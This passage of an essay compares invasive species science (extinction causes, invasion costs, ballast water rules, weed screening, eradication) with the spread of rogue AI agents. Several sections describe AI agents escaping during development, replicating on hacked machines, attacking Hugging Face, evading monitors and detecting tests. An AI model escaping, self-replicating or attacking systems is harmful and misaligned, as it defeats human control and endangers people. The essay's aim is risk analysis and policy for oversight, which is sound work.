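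Experiments can separate the two explanations. Andrew MacDougall and Roy Turkington removed the two dominant European grasses from plots of oak savanna in British Columbia and reported in 2005 that many native plants recovered less than they would have if the grasses had been the main problem. A lack of seeds seemed to limit the native plants more. MacDougall and Turkington called such invaders "passengers" rather than "drivers" of change. Gurevitch and Padilla's warning therefore applies most strongly to plants. The evidence that invasive predators cause declines is much stronger, because people have seen them eat the prey and, as on Guam, could sometimes link the losses to the predator's arrival.

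### Should origin matter?

In June 2011 Davis and 18 other ecologists published "Don't judge species on their origins" in *Nature*. They argued that conservationists should manage species according to the harm or good they do, and should stop treating "native" as a sign of virtue. The tamarisk, a Eurasian shrub that grows in the American Southwest, uses about as much water as native trees, and an endangered bird nests in it. But it had a reputation for draining rivers, and the authorities spent decades trying to get rid of it. The insect that was probably killing the most trees in North America at the time was a native beetle.

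*Nature* printed a reply the next month from Simberloff and 140 other scientists. They said that hardly anyone opposes introduced species as such, and that nobody is trying to eradicate wheat, for example. They also thought Davis and his colleagues had played down harm that takes decades to appear. Judging a species by its effects means waiting for them to appear, and by then it may be too late to remove the species.

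The Red List provides one test of whether a species' origin affects how much harm it does. In the 2017 data, native species contributed to 28 extinctions and introduced species to 300. No extinction had a native species as its only cause, and 19 of the 28 also involved an introduced species. When native species cause harm, people have often disturbed the ecosystem first. Hunters killed most of the North Pacific's sea otters, for example, which let native sea urchins multiply and destroy the kelp that Steller's sea cow ate. Experts may be more inclined to blame introduced species, but that is unlikely to account for a tenfold difference.

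Critics also point out that species have always moved between regions. Ricciardi (2007) replies that the present rate is several orders of magnitude higher than prehistoric rates and that every region is affected at once.

Both sides are partly right. Origin is useful for deciding which species to watch, because introduced species are much more likely than native ones to cause an extinction. But it is a poor basis for judging any one introduced species, since researchers have documented harm from only 6% of established foreign plants and 22% of invertebrates. The harm a species does can also vary from place to place. The comb jelly *Mnemiopsis* contributed to the collapse of anchovies in the Black Sea but not in the Mediterranean, the Baltic or the North Sea.

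### The charge of denialism

The argument became more bitter in 2017, when James Russell and Tim Blackburn wrote of a rise in "invasive species denialism". They accused some critics of manufacturing doubt about settled findings, and compared them to people who deny the harm of tobacco or the evidence for climate change. Anthony Ricciardi and Rachael Ryan then counted articles they considered denialist and reported that the number was growing exponentially.

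Davis and Matthew Chew rejected the label. Sarah Crowley and colleagues replied that people can accept every finding about an invader and still disagree about whether to kill it. The philosopher Mark Sagoff, answering Ricciardi and Ryan, argued that some supposed findings are true only by definition. For example, an island that gains a thousand foreign plants and loses three native ones has lost biodiversity if researchers count only native species.

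Sagoff's objection separates fact from value fairly well. It is a fact that New Zealand has roughly twice as many wild plant species as before, and that the world has three fewer. Whether New Zealand is better off depends on how much the distinctness of its own plants matters, which no survey can settle. But the charge of denialism had some justification where the dispute was about facts. Anyone who said after 2016 that introduced predators had not been a leading cause of island extinctions was wrong.

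More recently, the dispute has turned to the benefits of introduced species. In 2022 Sax and two colleagues argued that research had concentrated on the harm these species do and neglected what they contribute to people and nature. The IPBES assessment did record benefits, but Roy and colleagues state that these "do not mitigate or undo" the harm. That is partly a value judgement. A foreign tree that feeds a village does not bring back an extinct bird, but people still have to decide how much each matters. As of 2026, the role of invaders in extinctions is also in dispute. Peh and Bird call it poorly understood and want researchers to estimate the direct and indirect effects of several threats together in statistical models, rather than count how often each threat appears on a list.

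### What invasions cost

The American ecologist David Pimentel produced the most widely quoted early estimates of the cost of invasions. In 2005 he and two colleagues put the cost to the United States at $120 billion a year. Cats accounted for $17 billion of this, because Pimentel assumed that they killed 568 million birds a year and valued each bird at $30. He justified the $30 by noting that birdwatchers spend about 40 cents per bird seen, hunters $216 per bird shot, and conservationists $800 per bird reared for release. At 40 cents a bird, the cost of cats would be $227 million, and at $800 it would be $454 billion, nearly four times the total for all species.

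The estimate added another $19 billion for rats by assuming that 1.25 billion of them each destroyed $15 worth of grain and other goods. Nearly a third of the total therefore came from multiplying a rough number of animals by a rough cost per animal.

InvaCost, a public database that French researchers launched in 2020, instead collects published estimates, graded by reliability. From the more reliable ones, Christophe Diagne and colleagues calculated in 2021 that invasions cost the world at least $1.3 trillion between 1970 and 2017, including $163 billion in 2017 alone. The IPBES figure for 2019 is over $423 billion, about half a percent of the world's economic output. Damage made up 92% of that, and spending on control and prevention made up the rest.

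Most of the rise from $163 billion to $423 billion must come from added studies and changed methods. Roy and colleagues say that costs have quadrupled every decade since 1970. At that rate, they would grow by about a third in two years, but the estimate rose by 160%. Some of the reported growth since 1970 probably also reflects growing interest in measuring such costs.

Demetrio Boltovskoy and colleagues objected in 2022 that these totals leave out benefits, so they do not measure the net cost of invasions. But Roy and colleagues call their own figure a gross underestimate, because many species and countries remain unstudied. Both objections can be correct. The totals are good evidence that some invaders are very expensive, but a poor basis for estimating how much better off the world would be without introduced species, which include most of its crops.

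### Would rogue AI harm people by attack or by competition?

A rogue AI population could attack people directly, as a predator does, for example by disabling a hospital's computers. It could also compete with them by taking electricity, computing power and paid work. Past invasions suggest that attack would do serious harm sooner than competition would.

A rogue AI population could be dangerous as an attacker long before it was large enough for anyone to notice it as a competitor for power. METR's researchers put a dangerous population at more than 10,000 H100 chips. Each chip draws up to 700 watts, so if cooling and other equipment double that, 10,000 chips would need about 14 megawatts, roughly as much as 12,000 American homes. The population would have to double about eleven more times to use 1% of the world's electricity. Yet about 700 agents were enough to attack Hugging Face.

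The small number of plant extinctions caused by invaders does not guarantee that AI would take over jobs slowly. Plants compete slowly largely because established adults keep their places, whereas employers can remove workers. A company that stops hiring and loses 15% of its staff each year takes more than four years to shrink by half, much like a forest without seedlings, but it could also dismiss half its staff in a month. Most AI competition for jobs would come from systems that companies use on purpose, since rogue agents would have to hide what they are to get hired.

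Where companies do cut jobs by not replacing people who leave, the damage could stay hidden, as an extinction debt does. For example, they might stop training junior security staff because AI agents did the work more cheaply. Experienced people would remain for decades, and the shortage would become obvious only as they retired. If the agents then became untrustworthy, few people would know how to do the work without them.

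How far an attack went might depend on where the agents ran. Agents running on the machines they attacked would lose computing power if they wrecked them, so they would have a reason to keep the machines working. Agents with a secure supply of computing power elsewhere would be more like Guam's snakes and could keep attacking one kind of target until none was left. Some of the damage would be easier to reverse than the extinction of a snail species, because owners can often restore a wrecked computer from a backup. Other harm could be permanent, such as the death of a patient while a hospital was offline.

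## Preventing introductions

Keeping a harmful species out is usually cheaper than repairing the damage it does, and some damage cannot be repaired: nobody can bring back Guam's lost birds. Lodge, Simonin and colleagues conclude in *Risk analysis and bioeconomics of invasive species* (2016) that prevention has the greatest long-term net benefit of any policy. The clearest successes have come from treating everything that arrives by one route, such as ships' ballast water. AI developers could guard some routes in the same way, but they cannot take back a model after publishing its weights.

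### What prevention is worth

Leung, Lodge and colleagues (2002), in *An ounce of prevention or a pound of cure*, calculated how much it is worth paying to keep zebra mussels, which clog water pipes, out of a lake with a power plant. Prevention pays if:

C ≤ E × (W₀ − W₁)

C is the monthly cost of prevention, and E is how much prevention lowers the chance of invasion that month. W₀ is the total future benefit, minus costs, from a lake without mussels, and W₁ is the same for a lake that mussels have just invaded. Both values are for a lake that people manage as well as possible from then on.

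Zebra mussels invaded 44% of 95 Michigan lakes in seven years, or about 0.7% of the remaining lakes each month. Cutting that monthly risk by a tenth, or 0.07 percentage points, is worth up to $27,000 a month ($324,000 a year) in the model, which implies that an invasion costs about $39 million. In 2001 the US Fish and Wildlife Service gave the states $825,000 to deal with all aquatic invaders in all their lakes.

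The comparison is a little unfair, since most lakes have no power plant. The $324,000 is also the most such protection would be worth, and nobody had measured what it would cost or how well it would work. But the model counts only damage to industry and leaves out the native mussels that zebra mussels kill.

Reducing the risk by a tenth mainly delays an invasion, raising the average wait from about 12 years to a little over 13. The plant saves money until the mussels arrive.

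These savings are hard to see. Even without prevention, a lake has a 92% chance of avoiding invasion in a given year, so a year without an invasion is almost no evidence that inspections work. Politicians who want results before the next election have little reason to pay for inspections. In a simplified example, Leung and colleagues found that prevention was a good investment over 25 years, but that the best policy over five years was to spend nothing on it.

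Most places also have many routes of entry. If a species arrives equally often by five routes, closing one still leaves 80% of the arrivals.

### Ballast water

Ships take on ballast water to stay stable when they carry little cargo, and pump it out when they load. Animals in the water travel with the ships. *Vector control reduces the rate of species invasion* (Ricciardi and MacIsaac, 2022) reports that ballast water is thought to have caused 65% of invasions in the Great Lakes and St Lawrence basin since 1959, when a new seaway let in large ocean ships.

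In 1993 Canada and the United States told arriving ships to replace fresh ballast water with seawater, which kills most freshwater animals. But researchers found 26 new invaders in the next 13 years, up from 19 in the previous 13. In The Conversation's *Ballast water management is reducing the flow of invasive species*, Ricciardi explains that the rule exempted ships that declared no ballast on board, which were most of the ships entering the seaway. Their "empty" tanks held an average of 47 tonnes of leftover water and 15 tonnes of sediment, with live animals in both. When these ships took on lake water at one port, it mixed with the leftovers, and they discharged the mixture at another port.

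Canada closed this gap in 2006, and the United States in 2008, by requiring all ocean-going ships to flush their tanks with seawater. Inspectors checked every ship. From 2007 to 2019 researchers found only four new invaders, 85% fewer than in the previous 13 years. Changes in water temperature, shipping traffic and search effort did not explain the fall, and neither did slow detection. If invaders went unnoticed for years, some of those found after 2006 would have arrived before the rule, and the true fall would be even larger.

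Controlling ballast water is unlikely to account for all of the improvement, though. If ballast water had brought 65% of the 26 invaders in the earlier period, stopping it completely would still have left about nine. Either ballast water had been bringing more than its usual share, or fewer species were arriving by other routes too. Ricciardi accepts that public education and bans on selling some species may have helped. The trade in live bait, aquarium pets and pond plants can still bring in new species.

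Worldwide, ships follow a 2004 convention of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency. IMO's *Implementing the Ballast Water Management Convention* describes its two standards. The exchange standard, D-1, requires ships to replace at least 95% of their ballast water in the open sea, ideally at least 200 nautical miles from land. The discharge standard, D-2, limits what may remain alive in the water they release:

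| Organisms | Limit |
|---|---|
| At least 50 micrometres across | Fewer than 10 per cubic metre |
| From 10 to 50 micrometres across | Fewer than 10 per millilitre |
| Cholera bacteria, *E. coli* and intestinal enterococci | Separate low limits for each |

The convention took effect only in 2017, and ships had until September 2024 to meet the discharge standard, which usually requires treatment equipment.

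A ship that releases 10,000 cubic metres of water just under these limits still releases nearly 100,000 of the larger organisms and nearly 100 billion of the smaller ones. The standard therefore reduces propagule pressure but does not eliminate it. The reduction may be enough to stop species that need to find mates, but it should work less well against animals such as water fleas, which can reproduce without mating.

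### Wood packaging

Wood-boring beetles travel in pallets and crates. Under ISPM 15, an international standard set in 2002, exporters heat or fumigate wood packaging and stamp it to show it has been treated. The original aim was to "practically eliminate" the risk from most of the pests that countries try to keep out.

*Effectiveness of the International Phytosanitary Standard ISPM No. 15* (Haack, Britton and colleagues, 2014) used random inspections at American ports from 2003 to 2009 to test whether the standard reduced infestations in wood packaging. Before the United States adopted the standard, 0.17% to 0.25% of shipments with wood packaging contained live wood-boring insects. Afterwards, about 0.11% did. The rate fell by 36% to 52%, depending on the starting date and whether the comparison included Mexico.

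Infested shipments are so rare that even this result is uncertain. In the comparison with the largest fall, inspectors found insects in 9 of 3,673 shipments before the change and 15 of 12,802 after it. Of the four comparisons, only this one was statistically significant, and only at the lenient 10% level. But a 90% fall would very probably have shown up in the data, so the standard did not come close to eliminating the insects.

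One reason is that the treatment isn't hot enough to kill every insect. The US Forest Service's *Heat Treatment Kills Most, but Not All, Wood Borers* reports that a few insects survived when the core of the wood reached the required 56°C, while none survived 30 minutes at 60°C. Insects can also move into wood after treatment, especially if it still has bark, and the standard did not require exporters to remove the bark until 2009. The results exclude China, whose packaging the United States had regulated since 1998, so they don't measure any earlier improvement there.

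A treatment standard for imported pallets can be worthwhile even if it stops only half the insects. In *Pathway-level risk analysis*, Leung, Springborn and colleagues (2014) estimated that treating America's imported pallets would cost $437 million at first, while an average wood-boring pest does $34 million of damage a year. But the annual benefit would grow as the standard kept out more pests, since each would have caused damage every year. The cumulative net benefit would be negative until 2024 but reach $11.9 billion by 2050, by which time the standard would have kept out about 105 species.

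That estimate is fragile because it uses the 52% reduction, the most favourable of the four, and assumes that arrivals grow in line with imports. If arrivals grow at a steady rate instead, the standard loses money. With all the uncertainties included, the standard paid off in only 53% of simulations. Leung and colleagues compare it to insurance, which seems right, because much of the expected benefit comes from avoiding a few very destructive pests.

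### Banned lists and approved lists

People also import plants and animals deliberately. Governments can ban the species they know to be harmful or require approval for every new one.

The United States mostly uses lists of banned species to control animal imports. Under the Lacey Act, a federal law, importers need a permit for species that the government has listed as injurious, but they can generally bring in unlisted species. The government listed the Burmese python in 2012. According to *Python Hunting*, a 2025 law article by Stone and Stone, pet owners and breeders probably released the snakes that overran Florida's Everglades, most plausibly starting before 1985.

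Under a 1996 New Zealand law, nobody may import or release a species that was not in the country before 29 July 1998 unless the Environmental Protection Authority approves it.

The two systems differ most over species that nobody has studied. A banned list lets them in, and officials may not learn that one is harmful until it has spread, which can take decades. An approval system keeps them out until someone makes a case for them. However, importers must pay for assessments, and some useful species never arrive because nobody thinks they are worth assessing.

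An approval rule also needs to cover most of the trade. Florida law requires a permit to import any foreign animal for sale or use, but residents can keep many nonvenomous reptiles as pets without one. Stone and Stone think the state is losing its battle with the pythons.

### Screening and the base-rate problem

An approval system needs a way to predict which species will cause trouble. The Australian Weed Risk Assessment consists of 49 questions about a plant's biology, native range and undesirable traits. Australia accepts plants that score below 1, rejects those that score above 6 and examines the rest further. *Agricultural Weed Assessment Calculator* cites an estimate that the system became profitable within ten years and will save Australia up to A$1.8 billion over 50 years.

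The assessment is nearly 90% accurate, according to University of Notre Dame's *New study demonstrates economic value of invasive species screening programs*. This sounds better than it is, because few imported plants are invasive. Suppose 2% of them are, and the assessment is right 90% of the time for both invasive and harmless plants. Out of 1,000 plants:

| | Rejected | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
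| 20 invasive | 18 | 2 |
| 980 harmless | 98 | 882 |

Only 18 of the 116 rejected plants, about 16%, are invasive. This share falls as invaders become rarer. *The Development of a Plant Risk Evaluation (PRE) Tool* estimates that between 0.1% and 1% of ornamental plants brought to the United States became invasive. At 1%, about 8% of rejected plants would be invasive, and at 0.1%, fewer than 1% would be.

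Researchers usually test these systems on samples with a much higher proportion of invaders than real imports contain. For example, Gordon, Gantz and colleagues (2012) included 39 major invaders in their sample when they adapted a New Zealand system for the United States in *Weed Risk Assessment for Aquatic Plants*. If 1% of imported species were invasive, a sample would need about 3,900 species to include that many invaders. A sample with so many invaders can show how often the system is right about invaders and about non-invaders, but it makes a rejection look much more reliable than it would be at a real border.

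Rejecting all 116 plants is still worthwhile if the damage from the 18 invaders would exceed the value of the 98 harmless plants. For that, the average invader must do more than 98/18, or about 5.4, times as much damage as a harmless plant is worth. This threshold rises to 11 if invaders make up 1% of imports, and to 111 if they make up 0.1%.

These ratios are not hard to reach for garden plants. North American nurseries sold about 105,000 cultivated varieties in 2008, so a gardener who cannot buy one more foreign shrub can easily find a substitute. A bad invader, however, can cost millions. The ratio must be higher if the damage comes late. At a discount rate of 3% a year, damage 50 years away counts for less than a quarter as much as damage today, which would raise the required ratio from 5.4 to about 24.

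Reuben Keller, David Lodge and David Finnoff found in *Risk assessment for invasive species produces net bioeconomic benefits* (2007) that Australia's plant screening paid off even though it kept out some harmless plants. UC Davis' *Risk assessments to block invasive wildlife pay off, study shows* reports a net benefit of about $54,000 to $141,000 per species for screening imported reptiles and amphibians.

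### Routes of entry for AI agents

A developer that keeps its weights private has to stop people and agents from copying them. One way is to limit how fast data can leave the computers that store them, which Anthropic said in May 2025 it had begun to do. A terabyte of weights takes a little over two hours to copy at 1 gigabit a second, but more than nine days at 10 megabits a second. Like saltwater flushing, the limit works regardless of who is responsible or how they do it. But it only gives someone time to notice, and OpenAI would have needed more than nine days to notice last summer.

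Tests before release come too late for agents that escape during development. OpenAI did not run its monitor on the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The 1993 ballast rule had a similar gap, because it exempted most of the ships that posed a risk.

Screening a new AI model is also harder than screening a plant. Some of the Australian questions are about whether the plant has become a weed elsewhere, and a new model has no such record. Models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested. However, developers release few models compared with the thousands of plants that nurseries import, so they can spend weeks studying each one.

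The base-rate problem is much worse when monitoring agents as they work. If one run in 100,000 involves an escape attempt and a monitor classifies 99% of runs correctly, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms for every real one. This is tolerable if an alarm only pauses the run for a second, more careful check, since a short pause does little harm. But if staff have to investigate every alarm themselves, they will soon start ignoring them.

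Publishing a model's weights differs from all these routes because the developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. Tests at the time of publication may also underestimate what the model can do, since users can later remove its refusals or give it better tools. These are good reasons to delay publication when the tests are unclear, as the developer can still publish the model later. The case for delay is weaker if equally capable models are already public, because withholding one more would protect little and would deprive researchers and defenders of its benefits.

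In their PNAS paper, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry call for complete central control over the reproduction of evolvable AI. A company could come close to this with a private model by letting only its own systems start new agents and by keeping count of them. It could also enlarge groups of agents gradually, as Crawley and Tanaka suggest. But no authority can control copies of models that are already public. New Zealand can enforce its approval rule because goods reach its islands through a limited number of ports, and the internet has nothing comparable. A more realistic rule would require approval before anyone publishes the weights of a model above some level of capability, although most countries with capable developers would have to take part.

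### Developers' replication thresholds

AI companies' safety frameworks list abilities that trigger stronger safeguards or delay a release. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI have both made self-replication less important in theirs. Anthropic's framework originally listed autonomous replication among the abilities that would require a stricter set of safeguards, called ASL-3. In 2024 Anthropic made it a "checkpoint" that did not by itself require those safeguards, and in 2026 it removed replication from the ASL-3 thresholds. OpenAI moved self-replication from the abilities it tracks to a research category, so it no longer delays releases.

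It is reasonable to expect a threshold for hacking ability to catch many of the dangerous models, because agents that replicate on other people's computers must first break into them or pay for them. But it would miss agents that rent computers with stolen money, and small models that can spread across poorly protected household devices without being especially good at hacking. Anthropic also dropped its replication threshold at an awkward time, in the same year that Palisade's tests showed Claude models rapidly getting better at installing a working AI model on a hacked machine. A replication test that led to closer monitoring, even if it did not delay release, would be a small burden compared with the harm it might prevent.

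### A legal proposal based on Florida's pythons

Stone and Stone use Florida's python laws as a model for regulating "abandoned AI", meaning machines such as delivery robots, driverless taxis and military drones that keep operating after their owners lose control of them or give them up. They propose licensing anyone who designs, manufactures, imports or owns risky machines, and putting a tag on each machine to identify its owner. Releasing a machine without control could be a crime. Some machines would need a kill switch, or parts that eventually wear out and stop them.

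The owner would also pay a fee or deposit in advance to fund the machine's capture if it were abandoned. Florida has no such fund for its pythons, and it cannot charge the people who released them because nobody knows who they were. It pays hunters by the hour, plus $50 for a python longer than four feet, more for each additional foot, and $200 for a nest.

Much of this would work better for robots than for software. A robot can carry a number plate, but anyone who copies an AI model can remove its tag. A bounty on software would also invite fraud, because people could easily make thousands of copies and hand them in for the reward.

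The most useful idea for AI agents is a test of control. A regulator could ask the registered owner to give a machine an instruction, and would treat the machine as abandoned if it did not obey within a set time. The regulator could check low-risk machines yearly and the most dangerous ones continuously. A regulator could similarly require an AI company to list all its running agents and show that it can stop any of them on request. The list would omit agents the company didn't know about, so the regulator would also need to compare it with the computing power in use.

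## Eradication and early detection

When a species gets past every inspection, people have to decide whether to try to eradicate it. Eradication means removing every individual from a defined area, as trappers did with Britain's coypus. Control only keeps numbers low, so it has to continue indefinitely. Eradication succeeds surprisingly often, largely because people tend to attempt it on small islands and against small infestations. Police and security companies have had less success removing networks of hijacked computers, the nearest thing to a rogue AI population that anyone has tried to eradicate.

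### How often eradication succeeds

Eradication works best on islands. Spatz, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication*, compiled records of 1,550 attempts to remove mammals, birds and other vertebrates from 998 islands between 1872 and 2019. They put the success rate at 88%, ranging from 73% for mice to 96% for stoats, mink and similar predators.

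*Determinants of successful arthropod eradication programs* (Tobin, Kean and colleagues, 2013) covers 672 programmes against insects and their relatives. Of these, 395 succeeded, 110 failed and 167 were unfinished or had no known outcome. The success rate is 78% without those 167, but known successes make up only 59% of all the programmes.

In *Which Factors Affect the Success or Failure of Eradication Campaigns*, Pluess, Jarošík and colleagues (2012) found that only 51% of campaigns against invertebrates, weeds and plant diseases succeeded. The figure is low partly because they counted every campaign still running at the end of 2009 as a failure.

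Weeds are much easier to eradicate when they cover a small area. Marcel Rejmánek and Michael Pitcairn reported in 2002 on 53 infestations that California's agriculture department had tried to eradicate. The department usually succeeded where the weed covered less than one hectare, but rarely where it covered more than 100 hectares.

| Target | Eradicated |
|---|---|
| Vertebrates on islands (Spatz and colleagues) | 1,081 of 1,227 (88%) |
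| Insects and other arthropods (Tobin and colleagues) | 395 of 505 (78%) |
| Invertebrates, weeds and plant diseases (Pluess and colleagues) | 88 of 173 (51%) |
| Californian weeds, under 1 hectare | Most |
| Californian weeds, 1 to 100 hectares | About a third |
| Californian weeds, 101 to 1,000 hectares | About a quarter |

### Why these rates are too optimistic for most invasions

The 88% success rate for islands leaves out 167 attempts after which the species came back. Counting them as failures lowers the rate to 78% overall, and from 88% to 72% for rats. Spatz and colleagues also say that people under-report failures. The islands were mostly tiny, and half of those cleared of rats covered no more than about 10 hectares. The success rate was 82% on islands where people live.

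The larger problem is that managers choose which species to try to eradicate. Nobody is trying to eradicate starlings from North America, so no database lists them as a failure. Tobin and colleagues included only programmes that aimed for complete removal, and one common reason for not attempting this is that the pest has already spread too far.

A few unusually easy species also appear repeatedly. The spongy moth accounts for 73 of the 672 insect programmes. Traps baited with synthetic female scent catch its males even where the moths are scarce.

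The record on continents is far worse. *Eradication of Australia's vertebrate pests* reported that none of the numerous attempts to eradicate a well-established introduced pest from a continent had succeeded. We can therefore infer very little from an 88% success rate about the chances of removing the pythons from Florida, for example.

### The conditions for success

In 1995 the Australian scientists Mary Bomford and Peter O'Brien set out conditions for eradication that managers still use. Eradication is possible only if people remove animals faster than the population grows at every density, no new animals arrive, and every animal that can breed is at risk. Even then, it is the better choice only if people can still detect the animals when few remain and the benefits outweigh the costs. According to Landcare Research, a campaign should not go ahead unless it can put every animal at risk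 and kill them faster than they increase.

The condition about growth is simple arithmetic. If a population multiplies by λ each year and people then remove a share h of it, the number left after t years is:

N = N₀ × [λ(1 − h)]^t

Suppose 1,000 animals increase by half each year (λ = 1.5) and trappers remove 60% of them annually (h = 0.6). The population shrinks to 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 of its size each year and falls below one animal after about 14 years. This would take about four years if trappers removed 90% annually, and about 66 if they removed 40%. If they remove less than a third each year, the population grows.

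Few campaigns can keep removing the same share of the population, because the last animals are the hardest to catch. On Little Barrier Island in New Zealand, trappers caught one feral cat for every 156 trap-nights (one trap set for one night) in 1979, but only one for about every 6,400 in 1980, the last year of the campaign. Suppose the trappers in the example could remove 60% of a large population but only 30% once fewer than 20 animals remained. In eight years they would cut the population by more than 98%, to about 17 animals, but it would then start growing by 5% a year.

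Missing a few animals altogether is just as bad. If 20 of the 1,000 never go near a trap and trappers remove all the others at once, the 20 will grow back to 1,000 in about ten years. If wariness of traps is heritable, the new population will also be much harder to catch.

An Allee effect makes eradication easier because a population below its critical size shrinks on its own. If the critical size in the example were 50, the trappers could stop after six years instead of 14. This is probably another reason people have eradicated so many spongy moth colonies.

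### Deciding that none are left

A search that finds nothing may mean that the animals have gone or that the searchers missed them. Suppose the chance that some remain is q before the search, and that one search would find them with probability p if they were there. After n searches that find nothing, the chance that some remain is:

q(1 − p)^n / [q(1 − p)^n + 1 − q]

Suppose there is a 50% chance that an invasive population is still present after an eradication attempt, and each search has a 40% chance of detecting it if it is. The chance that it is still present falls to about 7% after five searches that find nothing, and to about 0.6% after ten. It never reaches zero, so managers have to decide when to stop looking.

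That decision depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose each search costs $100,000, and wrongly declaring success costs $10 million because the population recovers. After five empty searches, there is a 7.2% chance that survivors remain, and a sixth search would have a 40% chance of finding them in time if they do. The sixth search therefore has about a 2.9% chance of preventing the $10 million loss, which makes it worth roughly $290,000. After eight empty searches, another is worth only about $66,000, which is less than it costs, so it makes sense to stop.

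All this depends on a good estimate of p, which is difficult to get for animals that are hard to find. About 200 rounds of sampling missed the spiny water flea in Lake Mendota. If each round had a 0.5% chance of catching one, there was a 37% chance that all 200 would miss it.

Waiting before declaring a pest eradicated makes any survivors much easier to find, because they breed. Ten insects that triple their numbers each generation become 270 after three generations. Tobin and colleagues explain that, by international convention, officials can usually declare a pest eradicated if adequate monitoring has found none for at least two to three generations. Weeds need longer monitoring because their seeds can survive in the soil for years after the last plant has gone.

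### Rats, hornets and mice

South Georgia, a British island in the South Atlantic, is the largest island ever cleared of rats. Helicopters spread poison bait over about 1,000 square kilometres in 2011, 2013 and 2015. Glaciers that the rats could not cross divided the island into separate areas, so the team could clear one area without rats moving in from the next. But the glaciers were retreating, and the rats would eventually have been able to get past them. In the summer of 2017–18, searchers with trained dogs and thousands of detection devices found no rats, and the team declared the island free of rodents in May 2018.

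The northern giant hornet, an Asian species that can destroy a honeybee colony within hours, turned up in Washington State in December 2019. State entomologists trapped live hornets, tied radio tags to them and followed them to their nests. They destroyed one nest in 2020 and three in 2021, and in December 2024 state and federal officials declared the hornet eradicated from the United States. Hornet colonies last one year, so three years without a confirmed sighting met the convention of waiting three generations before declaring eradication. Members of the public made about half of the confirmed finds, which would have been much less likely with a less noticeable insect, such as a small brown beetle.

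On Gough Island, another British island in the South Atlantic, mice eat albatross chicks alive. Helicopters spread bait there in 2021, as they had on South Georgia, but a camera filmed a surviving mouse that December. It is uncertain why some survived, but introduced slugs may have eaten too much of the bait. South Georgia's campaign had also removed mice, though only from two small areas. Mice seldom travel far, so a patch of ground without bait may cover a mouse's entire range, whereas a rat would soon leave it.

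Many of Gough's seabirds bred much better the season after the campaign, but the surviving mice soon repopulated the island. Without follow-up, a campaign that kills 99.9% of the animals may bring only a few good years.

### The return of the screwworm

The New World screwworm is a fly whose maggots eat the flesh of living animals. It is native to the Americas, so it is not strictly an invader, but the campaign against it is among the most ambitious eradications ever attempted. *Flesh-eating screwworm cases surge across U.S. southwest* (Gibbs, 2026) recounts that the United States was considered free of the fly from 1966, after aircraft and ground crews released huge numbers of sterile males. The United States and its neighbours then pushed the fly south through Mexico and Central America.

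Female screwworms usually mate only once, so one that mates with a sterile male has no young. Suppose an area has a million wild males and a million wild females, and the population would grow fivefold each generation without the programme. If people release nine million sterile males each generation, only one female in ten mates with a fertile male, so the population halves (5 × 0.1 = 0.5). Sterile males then outnumber wild ones by 18 to 1, and the next generation has only about 130,000 of each sex. The generations after that have about 9,500, then 50, then none.

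Sterile males therefore work best against the last few flies, which is the opposite of what happened with Little Barrier's cats. But the method fails if too few are released. With only three million sterile males, one female in four would find a fertile mate, and the population would grow by 25%. Three million would then be a smaller share of the next generation's males, so the population would grow even faster. A shortage of sterile flies can thus make a successful programme fail, rather than just slow it down.

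Officials in Panama and Costa Rica identified a new screwworm outbreak in 2023, and the fly then spread through Central America into Mexico. On 3 June 2026 the US Department of Agriculture confirmed it in a three-week-old calf in Texas (USDA APHIS, *USDA Confirms Presence of New World Screwworm in the United States*). By 6 November there were 116 confirmed animal cases across the Southwest, nearly 55% more than a week earlier. Some of the rise may reflect closer inspection. But Davies (2026) reported in *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest* that the fly was still spreading at the end of November and that there were too few sterile flies to fight it properly.

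The fly had repeatedly reinvaded the Southwest from Mexico after 1966, with a very large outbreak in Texas in 1972 and cases until 1982. It also reached the Florida Keys in 2016, where officials eradicated it in about six months. Eradication was far easier on a chain of small islands than in Texas, Arizona and New Mexico. Because the fly was still common in South America, countries further north had been relying on a permanent barrier of sterile flies in Panama. Bomford and O'Brien's condition that no new animals arrive was therefore met only while that barrier worked.

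### Early detection and rapid response

Early detection and rapid response means searching for new arrivals and removing them while the population is still small. Acting early matters because people can usually eradicate a one-hectare patch of the Californian weeds but usually fail with a patch of 100 hectares. If the patches are circular, the smaller has a radius of about 56 metres and the larger about 564. A weed that spreads outwards by 50 metres a year would grow from one size to the other in only about ten years.

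Pluess and colleagues found that eradication campaigns did better if they began within four years of someone noticing the infestation. The same team's earlier analysis of 136 campaigns had found no significant effect of reaction time, and only the extent of the infestation clearly mattered. The two results are consistent if acting quickly helps mainly by keeping the infestation small. Because species spread at different rates, four years may be soon enough for a slow-growing shrub but far too late for a fly.

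Tobin and colleagues also found that smaller infestations and easily detected species were easier to eradicate. Spending did not determine success. Costs depended mostly on the size of the infestation, so the most expensive programmes tended to be those that had started too late. This explanation is plausible, although the study had adequate cost figures for only 141 of the 672 programmes.

Eradication also requires someone with the power to act. Washington's entomologists, for example, needed landowners' permission to reach hornet nests. If officials take months to get permission, they may lose the chance to eradicate the species.

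### Conficker and Emotet

A botnet is a network of computers that criminals have infected and control remotely. People have been trying to eliminate botnets for about two decades, and those attempts are the best available evidence on how hard it would be to remove AI agents from other people's machines.

The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008, a month after Microsoft published a fix for the flaw it used, and infected millions of Windows computers. The infected machines checked a list of web addresses, which changed daily, for instructions. From early 2009, a coalition of companies and researchers registered or blocked those addresses, so the worm's operators could no longer use most of the network and eventually abandoned it.

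But the Conficker worm stayed on the computers. In 2015 Hadi Asghari, Michael Ciere and Michel van Eeten found that nearly a million machines were still infected after six years, even though a fix had been available before the worm appeared. Several countries had set up national centres to help owners clean their computers, but these had made no visible difference. Infections were disappearing more slowly than people were replacing old computers. In Bomford and O'Brien's terms, Conficker's opponents had controlled it well but could not put every member of the population at risk, because the owners did not know or did not care that their machines were infected.

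Police went further with Emotet, the criminal network that sold other gangs access to infected computers. In January 2021, authorities in eight countries took over its servers. In April they used those servers to send the infected computers an update that removed the program, so they didn't have to rely on the owners to do it. In November, Emotet's operators began rebuilding it using machines infected by another botnet, TrickBot. The police had cleaned up the computers, but people who could restart Emotet were still free. Its return resembles the screwworm's return from South America, except that it took ten months rather than decades.

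Both operations still did a lot of good. Conficker never became the weapon security experts had feared, and Emotet's victims had relief for most of a year. Suppressing a dangerous population can be well worth doing even if it will never eradicate that population.

### Could anyone eradicate a rogue AI population?

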